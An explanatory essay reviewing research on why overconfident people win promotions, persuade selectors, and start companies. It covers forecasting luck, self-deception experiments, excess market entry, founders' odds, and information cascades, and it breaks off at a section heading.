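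An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose inflation differs from its usual rate by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each forecaster sees a clue equal to the true difference plus an error with the same standard deviation. A careful forecaster predicts half the clue, because half of its variance is noise, while a rash one predicts the full clue. In a year when inflation is 2.2 points above its usual rate, there is only a 4% chance that the careful forecaster predicted more than 2 points above, because she needed a clue above 4. The rash forecaster needed a clue above 2, so his chance was 58%. Yet over many years his average squared error is twice as large as hers, and when he predicts inflation more than 2 points above its usual rate, he is wrong about four times in five.

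Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in three years of professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed the outcome by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the last period, after predicting high inflation when most others expected low inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

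Denrell argues that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence. This is too strong if some forecasters have much better information than others. In the example, a careful forecaster whose clues had a tenth of the error variance would predict the jump half the time, almost as often as the rash one. A correct prediction could then come from an unusually good forecaster or an unusually bad one, and one would need the full record, including the false alarms, to tell which. Denrell makes an exception for activities in which skill matters more than luck, such as Olympic sprinting. He thinks success in retail also takes real ability, but that success in trading and in new companies is much more a matter of luck.

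The same reasoning applies to managers' results. Suppose ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and half the managers run steady projects while half run volatile ones. A manager's result is her ability plus luck, and luck has a standard deviation of 1 on steady projects and 5 on volatile ones. The board cannot see which kind of project anyone ran.

| Result above the average | Chance that the project was volatile | Best estimate of the manager's ability |
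|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.22 |

Good results indicate ability up to a point, but beyond that they mostly show that the manager took a large risk. A board that wants the most capable person should therefore prefer a manager who finished 2 points above the average to one who finished 5 above. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, describes a related paradox in which the average skill of those who survive selection first rises and then falls, even though skill and risk-taking are unrelated.

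In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that companies may promote managers who relied on intuition and neglected the data to make a series of extreme predictions. This is a reasonable inference, but the *Wall Street Journal* forecasts cannot confirm it, because nobody was choosing a manager from among the forecasters. Denrell chose these forecasts because he thought the forecasters had no reason to be optimistic, but some may have made bold forecasts to attract attention, and predicting a disaster can do that as easily as predicting a boom.

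### Other explanations for confident CEOs

Perhaps confident managers win promotion because they are more able. Kaplan and Sorensen's *Are CEOs Different?* examines ability using about 2,600 assessments by the consulting firm ghSMART, which interviewed candidates for top management jobs for four hours each and rated them on 30 characteristics. Candidates for CEO had more general ability than candidates for chief financial officer (CFO), and were more charismatic, more strategic and better at getting things done. The ratings also predicted which candidates later became CEOs. Unlike most studies of executives, this one used assessments made before people got the job. But it could not test whether overconfidence helped candidates get the job, because ghSMART did not rate overconfidence.

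Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, filled part of this gap by following the candidates' later careers. They found 67 who went on to run public companies. Nine of these kept an option into its last year even though the shares were at least 40% above the fixed price. ghSMART had rated these nine lower for general ability and found them less analytical, worse at listening and less open to criticism. CEOs who issued overly optimistic earnings forecasts also had lower ratings for ability. Nine people is a very small group, but the result counts against the idea that late exercisers are excellent managers whose confidence is justified.

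Selection alone could make overconfident CEOs less able on average than realistic ones, even if overconfident managers are no less able in general. Suppose ability and overconfidence are unrelated among 400 managers, with 100 in each combination. A company promotes 15 who are able and overconfident, 10 who are able and realistic, 10 who are less able but overconfident, and 2 who are less able and realistic. Of the overconfident managers promoted, 60% are able, compared with 83% of the realistic ones. This happens because boldness can make up for lower ability, so the ratings of the nine CEOs are what we would expect if companies reward both traits.

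Low risk aversion is a more serious rival explanation. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial attitudes and corporate actions*, gave psychological tests to senior executives and found that CEOs were more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general population. They tested people already in their posts, so they could not observe who had been promoted or why. Comparing CEOs with CFOs is more informative, because both have reached the top of a company. According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Study: CEOs Are More Optimistic, More Open To Risk*, 80% of American CEOs were "very optimistic", compared with 65% of CFOs, though financial jobs may attract people who are already cautious.

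Since CEOs are unusual in both respects, a contest could have selected them for either. The option measure does not separate the two, because a manager who minds risk less has less reason to exercise her options early. Kaplan and colleagues point out that she can also defer tax by waiting. Other managers may have hedged against a fall in the share price, or may work for a company that does not let them sell. The advantage Banerjee and colleagues found may therefore belong partly to managers who tolerate risk and judge it correctly.

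The last possibility is that success made these people confident. Banerjee and colleagues measured confidence before the promotion, so the new job cannot have caused it, but earlier successes could have. Three good years in a division may make its manager overconfident, as in Gervais and Odean's model of traders, and also win her a promotion. Her overconfidence would then predict her promotion without helping to cause it.

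### A study that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to start well before a vacancy opened. They would ask every manager in the pool to estimate the chance that each of her projects would meet its target, and later compare the estimates with the results. They would also ask for the lowest and highest profit she thinks likely, to detect the overprecision that the option measure misses. Separate tests would measure ability and risk aversion. After the promotions, the researchers would test winners and losers again. If the winners were more overconfident than the losers only after the promotions, winning or the job itself would be the likely cause.

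The study by Banerjee and colleagues comes closest to this design so far. It measures confidence before the choice and compares each winner with the colleagues who lost. It lacks a record of what the candidates predicted, a measure of their risk aversion and the results of their own projects. By a rough calculation, a better study with about 200 promotions and four candidates for each would usually detect an effect as large as theirs, if researchers could measure overconfidence well.

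The project results would also show how overconfident managers win. If they win by taking risks, they should finish at the top and at the bottom more often than realistic managers do, and their advantage should grow with the number of candidates. A board that promotes on results alone should be equally likely to promote an overconfident manager and a realistic one with the same results. If it prefers the overconfident one, and she is no more able, the directors are probably responding to her confidence itself.

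## How displays of confidence sway those who choose leaders

It can be reasonable for directors to respond to a candidate's confidence. They cannot observe ability directly, and if able people are surer of themselves on average, confidence is some evidence of ability. Suppose half the candidates for a post are able, and 60% of the able ones come across as confident, compared with 30% of the rest. A director should then estimate a 67% chance that a confident candidate is able, and a 36% chance for a reserved one. Both estimates are right on average, but a third of the confident candidates are not able, and they have an advantage over able people who are reserved.

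Observers have trouble telling justified from unjustified confidence. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, note that both confident and overconfident people state their views boldly and loudly. They speak first, dominate the conversation and defer little to others. Tenney and colleagues draw here on Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012), who found that groups often treat people who wrongly think they are better than others as though they were. Members of such groups mostly show their confidence through their manner rather than announcing it, and the group gives them more status and influence.

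### When a group picks someone to compete for it

A group may lose nothing by deferring to a confident person in conversation. In *The Emergence of Male Leadership in Competitive Environments* (2012), Reuben, Rey-Biel and colleagues gave groups a reason to choose well. After all the members had done the same task, which took real effort, each group selected a leader to compete at it against other groups' leaders.

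The groups chose women much less often than the women's past results warranted. Men may have been more overconfident about how they had done or more willing to exaggerate it to the group, or men and women may have reacted differently to money. Reuben and colleagues found that men's overconfidence was the main reason. The successful men were more like Anna, the manager in the first section who believes her inflated figure, than like David, who knows that his is false.

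A group could protect itself by discounting what people claim. Paola Sapienza, one of the researchers, says in CFI.co's *Braggarts Become Leaders* (2013) that groups could treat a man's 5 as a 3, since everyone knows that men tend to overstate, but that they discount very little. Even a large discount would not help if it were the same for everyone. Suppose Maria solved 12 problems and says 12, while Peter solved 10 and says 14. If the group takes 3 off both claims, Peter still comes out ahead, and the group chooses someone who solved two fewer problems. To rank Maria first, it has to take more than 2 extra off Peter's claim, so it has to know that he exaggerates more. Sapienza suggests handicapping the biggest braggarts, which requires the same knowledge. Taking 3 off only men's claims would put Maria ahead, but it would also penalize men who report accurately.

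### How the chance to persuade others changes what people believe

Overconfident men may have impressed their groups with some other quality, such as charm. To show that confidence itself persuades, researchers have to change people's confidence without changing anything else about them. They can also test the theory, proposed by von Hippel and Trivers in 2011, that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Someone who believes an inflated claim isn't hiding a lie, so listeners have fewer signs of deception to detect.

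Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested both parts of this idea. Subjects took an intelligence test, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, acting as employers, that they had done well. The control group did not have this opportunity or know about it. Before anyone met an employer, all subjects privately estimated their chance of having one of the two best scores in a randomly chosen group.

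Subjects had a financial reason to answer honestly. Each named the chance of winning, *P*, at which a lottery for a prize seemed as good as a bet on having finished in the top two. In the usual version of this method, a computer then draws a lottery at random. The subject plays the lottery if its chance of winning is above *P*, and otherwise keeps the bet on herself. Someone who thinks her chance is 50% but says 80% will keep the bet even when offered a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. Exaggerating this much lowers her overall chance of winning the prize by 4.5 percentage points, so the answers should reveal what subjects really believed.

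Schwardmann and van der Weele's 2016 draft reported that subjects who expected to persuade someone were 50% more overconfident than the control group and responded significantly less to objective feedback about their performance. The feedback was partly random, so chance made some subjects more confident than others who had done equally well. Schwardmann and van der Weele used this difference to test whether confidence helps people persuade others, and found that the more confident subjects were more persuasive when they met the employers face to face.

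Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), a different team, reached similar results. They found that participants were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. When those who expected to persuade could look for feedback on their performance, they also searched in a way that brought them more good news. A candidate who does this will have evidence for her inflated view of herself, and may find that view harder to give up later.

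These results complicate the comparison of managers before and after a promotion. A manager who expects to compete for the job has a reason to persuade the board, and that alone may make her more confident before she is promoted. A contest could therefore make all the candidates more overconfident and then favor those whose overconfidence grew most.

Students in a laboratory have little practice in arguing for money, and experienced people might be better at keeping their own judgment separate from their case. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested this at international debating competitions, where the organizers assign sides of a topical question at random, so debaters cannot choose the side they already believe. Debaters came to believe facts that favored their side and became more confident that it was right. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory,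 but they persisted despite an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers. Because the debaters had persuaded themselves of a position rather than of their own ability, the result applies most directly to a manager defending a project to the board. It suggests that she may end up believing her own case even if she started with doubts and has defended many projects before.

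### Whether exposure damages an overconfident person

Overconfidence would help candidates only briefly if the people choosing leaders could correct their mistake after seeing results, but earlier studies disagreed about whether they do. Tenney and colleagues describe experiments in which eyewitnesses who had been confident but wrong about one memory became less believable about others. In another experiment, employers first preferred overconfident job applicants, then passed them over after learning that they had exaggerated a crucial skill, even though these applicants were as skilled as the others. But Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found no penalty in three studies. Groups gave confident people higher status, and members who later saw clear evidence of how those people had performed did not rank them below people who had judged themselves accurately.

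Tenney had led the work on eyewitnesses, and Anderson and Moore had worked on both studies that found benefits in overconfidence. Together they looked for a difference between the studies that could explain the conflicting results. People had stated how confident they were in the studies that found a penalty for overconfidence, but had mostly shown it through tone of voice and posture in the studies that didn't.

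In the first experiment, 444 people recruited online practiced guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Each then chose one of two men as a partner for a second round, in which the average of their two scores determined the chance of winning $50. Half of the participants read a statement from each man. One man said he had done better than the vast majority, and the other said he had probably scored below average. The rest watched a roughly 30-second video of each man talking about where he was from, without mentioning the test. One sat with his arms spread over the neighboring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly.

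Participants chose a candidate, learned that both men had scored below average in practice, and chose again. The table shows how many preferred the confident candidate in this experiment and three variations.

| Experiment | Participants | Stated confidence: before and after the scores | Confident manner only: before and after the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men | 444 | 68%, then 40% | 69%, then 67% |
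| Harder task, guessing ages | 201 | 59%, then 36% | 69%, then 66% |
| Two women | 311 | 69%, then 38% | 71%, then 66% |
| Two men, met in person | 256 | 60%, then 37% | 66%, then 65% |

At first, confidence helped candidates however they expressed it. Once participants saw the scores, most abandoned the candidate who had made a false claim, but about two thirds still chose the one who had only acted confident. In the two experiments that measured this, participants were also more willing to follow the candidates they wanted as partners.

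The false claim itself added little to the drop in the confident man's rating. In the first experiment, participants rated each man from 1 to 6. The confident man's rating fell by 1.59 points when he had made a claim and by 1.30 when he had only acted confident. The cautious man's rating depended more on whether he had made a claim. It fell by 0.62 points when he had only seemed timid, but did not fall at all when he had said that he expected a poor score. Ratings of the cautious man therefore accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the two conditions. In the experiment with women, the share was more than four fifths. Stated claims may matter more because they give an accurate person credit for being right than because they expose the boaster.

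The cautious candidate was also unusual, since few people who want to run a company tell the board that they are probably below average. If the rival had calmly claimed to be fairly good, the confident candidate might have had a smaller advantage at the start, and the rival might have gained less from the scores.

The pattern is consistent, and Tenney and colleagues registered their predictions in advance for most of the experiments. But the same team ran all the experiments, with only eight actors in the main roles, so some of the differences could come from how those actors looked and sounded. The result was weakest for women, whose ratings after the scores came out favored the confident candidate by a margin that could have been due to chance.

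### Why vague confidence is harder to punish

Tenney and colleagues think a confident manner still helps people after they fail because they can plausibly deny having claimed anything. A loud voice could mean the speaker is 60% or 95% sure, or it may have nothing to do with the task. In a further experiment with about 460 participants, both men responded to their poor scores by saying they had never been confident. On a believability scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the confident man 3.63 if he had only acted confident, but 2.33 if he had earlier claimed to have done very well.

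The difference depends on whether observers can connect the confidence to a result, not on whether it is expressed in words. In another experiment, 536 participants watched the same two men, neither of whom spoke. One nodded and tapped a tablet smoothly, while the other hesitated. Tenney and colleagues told some participants that the men were taking the emotion test and others that they were rating products online. After the poor scores came out, support for the confident man fell from 83% to 47% among participants who thought they had watched him take the test, but only from 77% to 63% among those who thought he had been rating products.

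Participants may also have had a sensible reason to keep preferring the confident man. The director in the opening example might give a test that an able candidate fails 20% of the time and a less able one fails 80% of the time. After a failure, the chance that a confident candidate is able falls from 67% to 33%, while for a reserved candidate it falls from 36% to about 13%. So if a confident manner is evidence of general ability, one bad score does not cancel that evidence. But if the candidate was confident about the test itself, then once the director knows the score, his claim shows only that he is a poor judge of himself.

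The last experiment gives some evidence on which explanation is right. In it, 302 students acted as managers and assessed two advisers on video, each of whom had made one good decision and one bad one. The confident adviser seemed sure of both decisions, while the cautious adviser seemed sure of only one. Among students who watched with sound, support for the confident adviser fell from 83% to 45% when they learned the outcomes. Among those who watched without sound, and so could not easily connect his manner to a particular decision, it fell from 73% to 56%. This second group still rated his confidence in the decisions at 4.91 out of 6, compared with 3.31 for the cautious adviser, so they had noticed his overconfidence but penalized it less. However, students who heard the sound thought he had been more confident still, and allowing for such differences made the effect smaller. Both explanations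 are probably partly right.

A board can rely on a candidate's confident manner only to the extent that it reflects ability. Tenney and colleagues could not measure that extent in their experiments, because they told the actors how to behave. They also made the candidates' reported scores equal, so participants lost nothing by choosing the confident one.

Claims of confidence are easier to check when they include a probability, though one forecast is seldom enough. Suppose a manager says she is 90% sure a project will meet its target, and it misses. This happens one time in ten even to a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate. If she says 90% about ten unrelated projects and only five succeed, the board has much better evidence that she is overconfident, because an accurate forecaster would do that badly only about once in 600 times. If she says only that she has great faith in her team,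 the board has nothing to count. And since a CEO makes few large decisions, even a board that insisted on figures might wait years for a useful record.

Observers responded in much the same way to different kinds of overconfidence. The candidates who claimed to be better than most were overplacing themselves, and the adviser who was too sure of his decisions was overprecise. Any of the three kinds may therefore help a manager in an interview if it makes her sound sure of herself.

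### How far the results apply to boards and investors

A director choosing a CEO knows much more about the candidate than someone who has watched a 30-second video. She can read the candidate's record, call former colleagues and spend hours in conversation, and she has more at stake than a chance to win $50. References are particularly useful if they reveal what the candidate promised and what happened next, because they give the director something she can check instead of a general impression. Long interviews may help too, as the ghSMART ratings suggest.

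But participants in these experiments received an undisputed score within minutes, while a director waits years for a company's results, which also depend on the economy, competitors and luck. A CEO can therefore nearly always find another explanation for a failure. Tenney and colleagues point out that people can also make an error easier to deny by attacking the credibility of whoever reports it. A long record of disputed results may leave a director more dependent on her impression of the person than a single clear test score would.

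Higher stakes do not necessarily solve the problem either. The debaters kept their biased beliefs even when they were paid ten times as much for accuracy, but they were the ones arguing, so the experiment does not show whether listeners with more money at risk would judge better. Directors and investors have an obvious reason to try harder, but that helps only if they know which signs to ignore.

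The laboratory results should apply best where people choose among strangers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that friends and coworkers may recognize when someone is more confident than usual, while job applicants, consultants and presidential candidates can benefit more from a bold manner. Investors who hear a short pitch from an unknown founder are also judging a stranger. Among CEO candidates, a confident manner should help outsiders more than people the directors have watched for years. Li and Tong's figures do not fully support this, since boards that had dismissed an overconfident CEO mostly chose realistic outsiders. However, those directors had just seen the harm overconfidence could do, and a candidate's option record may have little to do with how she behaved in the interview.

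## Why people who overrate their chances start companies

Founders need no board's approval to start a company, so the first selection happens when someone estimates her own chances and decides whether to leave her job. If two people have equally good ideas, the one who rates hers more highly is more likely to go ahead. Founders can therefore be overoptimistic as a group even if people in general judge their chances correctly on average.

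Suppose 900 people each have an idea for a business, and every idea has a 30% chance of success. A third of them put the chance at 10%, a third at 30% and a third at 50%, so the average estimate is right. Each will quit their job to start a company only if they think the chance of success is at least 40%. Only the 300 people who put their chance at 50% start companies, and about 90 of them succeed. The 300 who underestimated their chances by the same amount stay in their jobs, so surveys of founders leave them out.

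Entrepreneurs may be overconfident even if people's judgments are right on average, according to INSEAD Knowledge's account of a paper by Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia in *Organization Science*. Each judgment contains some error, and people who overrate their chances are more likely to start companies. Likewise, people who underestimate a project's dangers are more likely to go ahead with it.

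### Choosing among several ideas

Most people who might start a company have several other options. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that having a choice makes them overoptimistic about the option they pick. If they pick the one that seems most likely to succeed, they are more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them.

The example above can be extended to a person with two ideas. Each idea still has a 30% chance of success, and each estimate is still equally likely to be 10%, 30% or 50%, so there are nine equally likely pairs of estimates. The higher estimate is 50% in five of these pairs, 30% in three and 10% in one. Her average estimate for the idea she prefers is therefore 39%, although each idea has only a 30% chance.

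| Ideas considered | Average estimate for the best-looking idea | True chance | People with at least one idea that seems good enough to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | 39% | 30% | 56% |
| 3 | 43% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 98% |

Having more ideas makes people more overoptimistic about the one they prefer and more likely to start a company. The effect on overoptimism is weaker when the ideas differ a lot in quality. If one of the ten had an 80% chance of success, the person choosing would estimate its chance at 60% or more and the chance of any other at 50% or less. She would therefore always choose it, and her estimate would be right on average.

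*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were, as this theory predicts, more overoptimistic about their choices when there were many alternatives, when the alternatives' true values were close together, and when those values were more uncertain. The theory also implies that people overestimate an option before they choose it, whereas in theories of motivated reasoning they talk themselves into it afterward.

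A person who understood the problem could correct for it by lowering her estimate of the best-looking idea, just as a sensible board credits a manager with only part of a good result. The people Van den Steen describes don't do this, because they start from different beliefs and each thinks her own are correct. He calls them rational because they reason properly from those beliefs. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* instead describes people who fail to adjust as naive about statistics, but the founder makes the same mistake on either view.

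Van den Steen derives several other familiar errors from the same mechanism. If Ruth opens a bakery and Omar opens a bookshop, each probably thinks the other chose a worse business, so each expects to do better. They also tend to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside events. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), he shows that these biases make it harder for people to learn from experience.

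Looking at other people's companies may not help much, because only the projects that someone carried out leave a record. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, models people who judge a project by the average return on earlier projects that looked the same to them. For example, a cook who finds a restaurant site only moderately promising might look up the restaurants that opened on similar sites and find that most did well. But their owners often had other good reasons to open, such as a loyal clientele, and people without such reasons never opened. Jehiel finds that people who learn this way are overoptimistic and invest too much, provided that better impressions go with better returns.

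### Underrating the competition

A founder also has to judge her rivals. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) tested how well people do this. They had students decide whether to enter a market in which their earnings depended on their rank among the entrants. Ranks depended on chance in some rounds and on skill, such as performance in a trivia quiz, in others.

In a game of this kind, the top four entrants might earn $10 each on average, while everyone else who enters loses $10. With eight entrants, the industry's total profit is zero. With ten, the industry loses $20, an average of $2 per entrant. The average chance of finishing in the top four is then 40%, but if each entrant thinks hers is 60%, each expects to gain $2.

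Significantly more students entered when skill determined the ranks. Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014) point out in *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, a review of research on why people become entrepreneurs, that the students correctly predicted that too many people would enter. They expected the other entrants to lose money on average but thought they would make money themselves.

Camerer and Lovallo also told some students during recruitment that skill would affect their earnings, so the volunteers tended to be people who thought they were good at such quizzes. Excess entry was worse in these sessions, and the entrants as a group usually lost money when skill determined the ranks. Collins explains that the volunteers seem to have overlooked that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this "reference group neglect". A student who is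 better at trivia than 80% of her university may be only average among people who signed up for a trivia contest, and a good cook may be only average among people who open restaurants.

Overplacement is the natural explanation, but some people may enjoy competing. Åstebro and colleagues describe an experiment in which Holm, Opper and Nee (2013) gave a similar task to 700 Chinese entrepreneurs who ran firms with at least ten employees, and to 200 other people. The entrepreneurs were more willing to enter contests of skill, but on average they did not overrate their performance relative to the other group.

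Later experiments also showed that people do not enter every market too readily. In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) gave 160 people, in groups of 40, an easy and a hard ten-question quiz. Each person chose one quiz on which to compete for a prize. The higher people ranked among those who chose the same quiz, the more tickets they got in a draw. One prize was $90 and the other $45, so about two thirds of the participants should have competed for the larger one.

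About two thirds of participants chose the easy quiz whichever prize it carried (70% when it offered $90 and 64% when it offered $45). They could expect to win $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the hard quiz. Of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have done better on the hard one, while only 11 of the 53 who chose the hard quiz would have done better on the easy one.

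As in Moore and Healy's experiment, participants ranked themselves too high on the easy quiz, even though they underestimated their own scores. On the hard quiz, they ranked themselves slightly too low, even though they overestimated their scores. These beliefs about rank help explain the decisions to enter, because Cain and colleagues found across their experiments that people entered where they thought they ranked well. Overestimating their own score did not make people more likely to enter.

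According to Collins, an earlier experiment by Moore and colleagues (2007) had the same result, with too many people entering an industry that looked easy and too few entering one that looked hard. Cain and colleagues also compared real industries and found that entry was related to how easy it seemed to compete. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because an industry that looks easy may also be cheaper to enter.

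A difficult industry can have overconfident founders even when it has too few founders overall. Most people underestimate how they compare with others in a difficult field, but nobody has to enter one, and Cain and colleagues argue that the few who do are the people who believe they are better than the rest. Some of them are right, while others have overestimated how they compare.

### What founders expect and what happens to them

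In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked 2,994 new American business owners for the odds that their own business would succeed and the odds that "any business like yours" would. About 64% had started their businesses, and most of the others had bought theirs. The owners had a lot at stake, since half had invested at least $20,000 and the median owner worked 60 hours a week or more.

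| Stated odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 or better | 81% of owners | 39% of owners |
| 10 in 10 | 33% of owners | 11% of owners |
| Average | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |

Only 5% of the owners thought their own odds were worse than those of similar businesses, while 68% thought they were better. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

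The comparison is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because a business that changes hands has not necessarily failed, and the survey did not define success. The median owner had also been in business for a year, so the sample left out those who had already given up, and the remaining owners had some reason to expect better odds than a brand-new business. Even so, a third of them felt certain of success, and it is hard to believe that so many were right to.

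Cooper and colleagues expected owners with more education, experience and money to be more optimistic. But these factors explained only about 1% of the differences in the odds owners gave themselves, and poorly prepared owners were about as confident as well-prepared ones. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of a choice once they have made it, which would affect both groups. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose well-prepared people have a 50% chance of success and poorly prepared people a 30% chance, that both make errors of up to 20 points as before, and that both start a company only if they estimate their chance at 40% or more. The well-prepared founders will then expect a 60% chance on average and the poorly prepared ones 50%. Their estimates are only half as far apart as their true chances, because poorly prepared people start companies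 only if they greatly overestimate their own.

Åstebro and colleagues cite Shane's (2009) report that American entrepreneurs thought they were more than five times as likely to reach $10 million in sales as they were. Fewer than 1% of the 510,654 businesses founded in the United States in 1996 had sales above $10 million six years later, and more than half had failed.

Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014) used a British survey that followed the same people from 1991 to 2008. They measured people's optimism before they started businesses by comparing what they expected to earn as employees with what they then earned. Among those who later worked for themselves, people who had been too optimistic as employees earned less from their businesses than the pessimists did, after allowing for ability. This is what one would expect if optimists start businesses that a more realistic person would turn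 down.

In Van den Steen's model, a founder needs only to have misjudged the business idea she chose, but founders' optimism also seems to be partly a lasting trait. Puri and Robinson (2007) found that people who expected to live longer than actuarial tables predicted were more likely to be entrepreneurs, and how long someone expects to live has little to do with choosing a business idea. However, being more optimistic than other people is not always a mistake. In monthly Swedish surveys, Bengtsson and Ekeblom (2014) found that entrepreneurs were more optimistic than others about the national economy and that their forecasts were also more accurate.

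### Inventors who ignored advice to stop

An outside assessment of a project makes it easier to tell misplaced confidence from good private information. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, studied Canadian inventors who had paid for an evaluation from a center that began at the University of Waterloo. Of those the center advised to stop, 29% kept spending money on their projects and 51% kept spending time. The advice was good, because their further efforts produced little or nothing of value.

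The study compared 820 inventors with 300 members of the Canadian public. The inventors overestimated their performance on a general knowledge test more than the public did, and they were more optimistic that good things would happen to them. After receiving the advice, optimistic inventors spent 166% more than pessimistic ones, but overestimation on the test made no difference to spending. Perhaps the test was too unrelated to the inventors' projects to show how they misjudged those projects.

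Past spending was also linked to later spending. An inventor who had spent $10,000 before the advice typically spent another $10,000 after it. Inventors may have been reluctant to accept a loss, but people who believe most strongly in a project also tend to spend more on it from the start, so past spending may partly reflect the same optimism.

Some of these inventors may have known the odds and wanted a chance at a fortune. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) examined 1,091 inventions and found that only 7% to 9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%. A person who invested in all of them would have earned 11.4% a year, more than a risk-free investment but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities.

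### When starting a company makes sense anyway

Economists have proposed several reasons why someone with accurate beliefs might start a company despite poor average results, including the small chance of a very large gain. According to Åstebro and colleagues, Hall and Woodward (2010) studied American companies financed by venture capital, money from investors who buy shares in young companies that could grow fast. The founders' shares ended up worthless in almost three quarters of these companies, but their average value was $5.8 million because a few companies did extremely well. Hall and Woodward calculated that a person with normal risk aversion should still refuse this gamble.

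Founders may be unusually willing to take risks, but the evidence is mixed. Hvide and Panos (2014) found that Norwegians who put more of their wealth into shares were more likely to start companies, and that their companies did worse. However, when Holm and colleagues had people choose between safe and risky payments of real money, their Chinese entrepreneurs chose no differently from other people. A preference for long shots may itself come from optimism. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2014) offered students and executives lotteries with known odds, so that nobody could overrate their own skill, and concluded that those who preferred a small chance of a large prize did so mainly out of optimism.

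The option to quit makes founding a company more attractive, even to people with no unusual taste for risk. For example, someone who earns $50,000 a year and plans ten years ahead could try a business for a year, earning only $20,000. It has a 20% chance of working, in which case she will earn $80,000 in each of the other nine years. Otherwise she goes back to her old salary. Trying costs her $30,000 in the first year and brings in an average of $54,000 later, so she is right to try, although four out of five people who do so will end up poorer. If those who failed carried on at $20,000 a year instead, the average gain of $24,000 would become an average loss of $192,000.

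Many founders give up quickly. Half of the companies founded in the United States between 1976 and 2001 had closed within four years. But others stay even though they could earn more elsewhere, and the option to quit cannot explain why. Hamilton (2000) estimated that people who had been in business for ten years earned a median of 35% less than they would have in paid employment.

The desire for independence may better explain why people start companies. In surveys of new American businesses, Hurst and Pugsley (2011) found that most owners had no plans to grow and gave benefits other than money as a main reason for working for themselves. Experiments also show that people will pay for control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that students in Zurich required about 17% more money on average to let someone else make a decision for them.

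The desire for independence or a shot at a fortune can explain why someone would start a company with a 30% chance of success, but not why she would put the chance at 80%. The stated odds are therefore still evidence of overestimation, although founders may have exaggerated them to the interviewer or to themselves. Åstebro and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for all the evidence. The mix of explanations probably varies with the kind of company. Independence is a good reason to open a plumbing business, but a weaker one to start a company that will grow with investors' money, since founders usually have to give up some control to get it.

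## How overconfident entrepreneurs can persist despite their losses

*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) explains how overconfident founders could persist even if they lose money on average. Such losses might otherwise make them rare, since those who fail have less to invest next time and other people can learn from watching them. In the model, overconfident people do worse than others but can survive because they reveal information that helps their group. Writers often cite the paper alongside models of how overconfident people become leaders, but it contains no promotion tournament or venture investor, so it doesn't explain why anyone would choose an overconfident person for a job.

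### How an information cascade starts

The model builds on work that Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published in 1992. People choose one after another between two options, such as adopting or rejecting a new technology. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that only she has seen. She also sees earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own signals, so others learn nothing new from their choices.

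*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz et al., 2017) describes a classroom version. An urn holds either two blue balls and one yellow or two yellow and one blue. Each student draws a ball, hides it from the class, puts it back and announces a guess about the majority color. If the first two students say blue, the third should say blue even if she drew yellow, because two draws outweigh one. The fourth student therefore learns nothing from her guess, so he should say blue too, and so should everyone after him. The whole class can be wrong because the first two students happened to draw the rarer color.

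Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, and people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own signal. The first two people are then both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). The third person should then copy them, because her own signal is right only 70% of the time. But the thousandth person is in the same position and is also right only 84% of the time, even though a thousand people's signals combined would be enough to make her almost certain.

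An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Here, each person who copies others creates one, because she does what is best for herself but deprives everyone after her of a piece of evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that cascades of copying are fragile, because a little new public evidence can end one.

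### What one overconfident person adds

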